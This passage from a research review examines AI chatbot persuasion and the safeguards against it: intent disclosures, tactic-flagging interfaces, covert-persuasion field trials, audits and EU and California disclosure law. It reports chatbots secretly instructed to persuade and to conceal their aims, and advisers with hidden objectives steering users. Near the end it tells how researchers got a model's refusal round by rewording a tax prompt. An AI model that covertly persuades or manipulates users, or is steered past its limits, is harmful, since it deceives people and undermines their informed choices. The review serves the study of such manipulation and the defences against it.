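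The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and gained signatures mostly among those who already had. Someone who agrees with a petition may need a reminder or a simple plan for signing it more than they need another fact. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on support and its effect on signing, but they had only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

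People outside paid experiments may also never hear the argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment where a chatbot tried to work universal basic income into people's ordinary conversations. The researchers changed the platform to create more openings for the topic, but 40% of the people the chatbot was supposed to persuade still never encountered the topic.

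## What the evidence implies for safeguards against manipulation

A resident can learn from an authorship label that a machine is arguing for a congestion charge, but not that a camera firm instructed it to persuade them. Laws on chatbots mostly require this kind of label. In experiments, telling people about a chatbot's aim has usually protected them much better than labeling it as a machine.

### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

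Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two kinds of notice in late July 2026, the week before the EU's labelling rules took effect. They recruited 1,500 British adults, with quotas for sex, age and party, and had each rate one of 60 policies before and after a conversation with GPT-5.6 Terra. The model used facts to argue for the policy and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. All participants read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The model had no information about which notice participants had seen, so it could not adapt its replies to the notice.

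The control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first spent at least ten seconds on a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge. The card said that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person", and a banner repeated this throughout the conversation.

The third group saw the same card with an added intent disclosure, which began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the position the chatbot would defend, said the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, and quoted the instructions. It also warned that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions. The banner repeated that the chatbot was instructed to change the reader's opinion.

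| Notice | Participants | Average rise in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 |

In the researchers' statistical model, the AI label changed persuasion by only 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 2.1. That is well within the 3.7-point difference they had decided beforehand to treat as unimportant. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But it gave them almost no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group, including the control group, said afterwards that they had talked with an AI.

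Adding the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw it were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing back more in their heads. They were not detectably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so the drop was not just a result of people leaving early.

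The disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted to see them resist. The chatbot still moved people by about 6 points when they knew what it was doing.

### Why a similar notice did little against conspiracy theories

When Costello and colleagues told believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to persuade them, the notice made no detectable difference. Another test of warnings helps explain why the two results differ.

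In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a model that tried to change their political views. In one experiment GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and in the other Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions. Some participants first read a general warning that language models can have motives besides giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. In the Grok experiment, some also learned which side the model would take, but this made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

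| Study | What the notice told people | Topic | Reduction in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim, position and secret instructions | British policies | 54% (35% to 73%) |
| Orchinik and Rand | Models may have motives and be selective | American politics | 48% (37% to 60%) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT leans towards the party you oppose | Economic misconceptions | 28% |
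| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to persuade you | Conspiracy theories | 16% (−23% to 56%) |

The figures in the first and last rows are the difference in points divided by the average change without the notice. Orchinik and Rand's figure depends on how they combined their experiments. When they pooled the results in points, the warnings reduced attitude change by 2.1 points, compared with an average change of 8.4 points without a warning, which would make the reduction about a quarter instead of a half. But the 8.4 is very imprecise because attitude change varied so much between the experiments and topics.

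Chance could explain part of the disagreement, since the wide interval for the conspiracy experiment includes a reduction of more than half. If the two notices had the same proportional effect, a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in ten.

The wording of a notice probably matters too. The introduction to the conspiracy experiment also described the AI as neutral, whereas the other three notices gave people a reason to doubt that the account would be fair. Someone can know that a doctor wants to persuade them to stop smoking and still trust the doctor's facts.

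Timing is a weaker explanation, because participants in all four studies received the notices before the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's banner also stayed on the screen, which may have helped a little.

Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently in disputes about facts than in disputes about political attitudes. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning reduced persuasion about partly factual economic claims, though by less than warnings on policy arguments did. Perhaps warned readers examine the arguments more closely, and the case against most conspiracy theories holds up better than a one-sided case for a policy. If so, disclosure would help most where the arguments are weakest. To test this, researchers would need to attach the same notice to true and false arguments about the same claims.

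### Pointing out tactics during a conversation

A single notice at the start of a conversation can't show people which parts to distrust, and their own impressions are a poor guide. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a study by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

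Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that identifies emotionally manipulative tactics as they appear. It highlights the wording, explains how the tactic might work and what hidden incentive it might serve, and keeps a running summary of the conversation. In their study, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. Those who used the interface shifted 78% less towards the AI's objective than those who did not.

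This is the largest reduction in any of these studies, but all the participants were talking with a manipulative AI. The experiment therefore can't show how often the interface would wrongly flag an honest adviser, or how much good advice people would then reject. Outside an experiment, the interface would also usually have to infer the hidden incentive from the conversation. Because it detects emotional pressure, it may do little against a chatbot that misleads people by calmly presenting selected facts.

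### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Persuasion can also occur in conversations that seem to be about something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 registered voters an AI assistant for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the assistants to argue against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, and left the rest unmodified. At the end, some people with an unmodified assistant had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

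Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, those effects would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The tenfold larger effect of the open conversation does not show that an AI persuades better when it is open about its aim, which would be the reverse of what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, because the two treatments differed in many other ways. The covert assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations and was instructed to do so only in passing. In those conversations, the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers measured attitudes immediately after the open conversation, but days or weeks could pass between a covert remark and the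 final survey.

Other results from the study suggest that these differences account for much of the gap. Among people who heard the covert argument, the estimated effect doubles to 0.068. Among those who also had an opening for it within a day of the survey, it is about 0.14, although the researchers warn against treating that estimate as causal. In an earlier trial, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions to be positive about it. That conversation moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. To isolate the effect of disclosure, the researchers would have needed to hold the same conversation about basic income with and without a notice.

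The study suggests two other protections, though both have gaps. Users of the modified assistants were slightly more likely than users of unmodified ones to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale), and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they used it about as much as before and trusted it no less, so an operator might accept these drawbacks.

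The other protection is auditing. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect it by sending the same questions repeatedly and looking for changes in the answers. But an audit might miss persuasion that depends on who is asking. The assistants in this experiment argued for basic income when talking to opponents and against it when talking to supporters, so an auditor would have needed accounts expressing a range of opinions, and perhaps weeks of ordinary conversation on each.

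### What the law requires people to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must add marks that software can detect. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

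The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a chatbot's notice must identify the other party as artificial and not human. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough. The exception for obvious cases applies only where there is "almost no doubt left". The guidelines also call for reminders in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice.

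According to one passage, AI agents that deal with other people on someone's behalf, for example by negotiating or managing correspondence, should disclose who they represent as well as their own identity. An agent writing to residents for the camera firm should therefore name the firm, but would not have to say that its job was to win support for the charge.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved their content on 20 July. It said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The Commission's page on the guidelines, last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers them in the other EU languages.

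California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, when the purpose is to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Operators who clearly disclose that the bot is a bot are not liable. Whether the section applies depends on the operator's aim, but operators do not have to disclose that aim.

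| Rule | AI identity | AI origin of content | Persuasive aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, chatbots | Yes, unless obvious | No | No |
| EU, generated content | No | Yes, in marks that software can read | No |
| EU, deepfakes and public-interest text | No | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| California, bots that sell or seek votes | Yes | No | No |

None of these rules would produce the notice that halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The label they tested on its own follows the EU's rule for chatbots, and it made no detectable difference. A think tank, interface, similarly criticizes that rule because a label doesn't tell people whether content is accurate or manipulative, and because harmless content carries the same label as a misleading deepfake.

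Identity labels may still be useful where people can't tell that they are dealing with a machine, such as on social media or the phone. A chatbot that complies with Article 50 of the EU AI Act can still be unlawful, because the Act separately prohibits certain practices. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's rules on political advertising would be a better model for persuasive chatbots. Those rules require advertisers to name their sponsors and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how they chose them.

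### Checking claims automatically

Software could do the checking that readers don't. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbots' answers some of the time, and only 14 people said they always did. Browsing records suggest that people open the cited sources much less often than the survey responses imply.

Researchers know more about how well tools that assess the credibility of claims work than about how people respond to them. Li and Aral's coloured highlights lowered trust in AI answers, and *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* found that incorrect AI judgements about news can mislead people. The most relevant experiment here would have people talk with a misleading chatbot while an independent checker marked its claims, and would measure how much their beliefs changed. Neither study did this, and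 there seems to be no published experiment that has.

Even perfect fact-checking would leave much of a chatbot's persuasive effect in place. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 95.7% of the chatbot's checkable claims were accurate. If each claim contributed equally, removing all the false ones would have reduced the 12.6-point effect by about half a point. Disclosing the chatbot's aim reduced it by more than 6 points. Fact-checking should help much more against a chatbot that relies mainly on false claims, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it promoted conspiracy theories.

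People who rely on a checker may also get no better at judging claims themselves, as happened with the corrective conversations in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*.

### Publishing how accurate a chatbot has been

Jones and colleagues found that people learned to distrust a bad adviser when someone else told them the right answers, but mostly did not without that feedback. Chatbot users seldom get it. An independent organisation could provide some by testing chatbots on questions with known answers and publishing the results.

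Large-scale testing would also be far more precise than one person's experience. An organisation that checked 400 answers would know a chatbot's accuracy on such questions to within about 5 percentage points.

Whether people would use the scores is less clear. Jones and colleagues gave feedback on each answer soon after participants chose it, which is more vivid than a number on a website. Pezzo and Beckstead's patients did take an AI's better record into account, but a confident tone made Sah and colleagues' participants less interested in an adviser's record. Published scores would need to be tested as a safeguard against persuasion by showing them to some people and not others.

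A chatbot's high score on medicine or history would also be a poor guide to how fairly it treats the congestion charge, because there is no agreed list of right answers on that topic.

### Recording who set the aim

Intent disclosures work only if they are true, and operators have a reason to omit them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing the chatbot's aim cut the campaign's influence by about half. People also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties against it. Few campaigns would accept those consequences voluntarily, and one that stayed silent could look like one with nothing to disclose.

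Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue for binding disclosures that outsiders can audit. The rules could require an operator to keep a dated record of a chatbot's instructions, who wrote them and who paid. An auditor could then compare the record with the notices users saw.

A modest chance of being caught might be enough to deter campaigns from hiding their aims. Suppose hiding an aim were worth €1 million to a campaign, and the EU's maximum fine of €15 million applied, which it currently does not. Hiding the aim would pay only if the chance of detection were below 1 in 16, or about 6%. The threshold would be higher for a small firm that could close down before paying the fine.

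The third notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment showed participants the real instructions, which makes it the closest thing to a test of such records with people. Nobody seems to have tested a public register, which people would have to look up themselves. People rarely open citations, which suggests that few would consult a register, so it would mainly serve journalists and regulators.

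A model's instructions also don't reveal every influence on its answers. Smith and colleagues point out that training can introduce its own incentives, such as a tendency to agree with users. A developer who trained a model to favour road charging could truthfully publish instructions for it to be balanced.

### Requiring developers to make chatbots accurate

Requiring chatbots to be accurate would protect people without asking them to read a notice, open a source or remember a score. Neither Article 50 nor the California section includes such a requirement. The evidence for one comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, who found that instructing GPT-4o to be accurate weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories much more than its arguments against them. Researchers have not directly compared how the notices in the other experiments affect arguments for true and false conclusions, so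 it is unknown whether those notices are similarly selective.

The protection is weaker where good evidence exists on both sides. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's preparations also show how easily an operator can get around a model's own limits. In 5 of 10 trial runs, GPT-5.6 Terra refused to campaign for a flat tax that would mean "higher taxes for lower-income individuals". After the researchers changed the wording to say that some of those people "may pay more tax", the model argued for the policy in all 10 runs.

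A regulator could not show that a model is safe just by counting the manipulative or false sentences in its output. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* describes a study with 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it manipulated people. Developers would need to measure changes in people's beliefs, preferably on questions where the truth is known.

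### What safeguards cost

A warning that made people doubt everything chatbots say could do more harm than good, because most of what people ask them has nothing to do with persuasion. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. The estimated fall was 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely. This is reassuring, but they measured trust in the same session as the warning and did not test whether warned people also rejected good information.

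Suppose a person has ten conversations on different subjects. Nine are accurate, and each moves the person 10 points towards the truth. The other is misleading and moves the person 10 points away from it.

| Warning | Net movement towards the truth |
|---|---|
| None | 80 points |
| Before every conversation, halving its effect | 40 points |
| Before the misleading conversation only | 85 points |

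On these numbers, warning people about every conversation would help only if most conversations were misleading. A notice about a chatbot's aim is better targeted, since it appears only when someone has instructed the chatbot to persuade. But honest persuaders would have to show it too. A health service that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might lose a similar share of its influence to the share the camera firm lost, even if it told people nothing false.

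People may also stop noticing warnings. Participants in these experiments saw one notice, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's had to spend ten seconds on it. Someone who sees the same notice every day may click past it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their effect could weaken with repetition. The Commission warns of "banner blindness" in its guidelines, but no study here measured it over weeks of use. Too much detail can also put people off. When Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of their interface, most had made little use of a side panel listing every tactic, which they described as overwhelming. They preferred short tags beneath the messages.

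Automatic checkers also need to be checked. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their checker's ratings with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 of the roughly 669,000 messages it processed, and the ratings agreed closely. Even with close agreement overall, a checker could still be biased against one side of a dispute, such as the case for the congestion charge. A company would have a reason to be lenient when checking its own chatbot, and a government might have one when checking claims about itself.

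Readers can't tell whether a fact-checking program is biased by inspecting its software, so they would again have to judge a source by its reputation. Outsiders could regularly test the program on claims they had already verified as true or false, half favouring each side of a dispute, and publish its error rate for each half.
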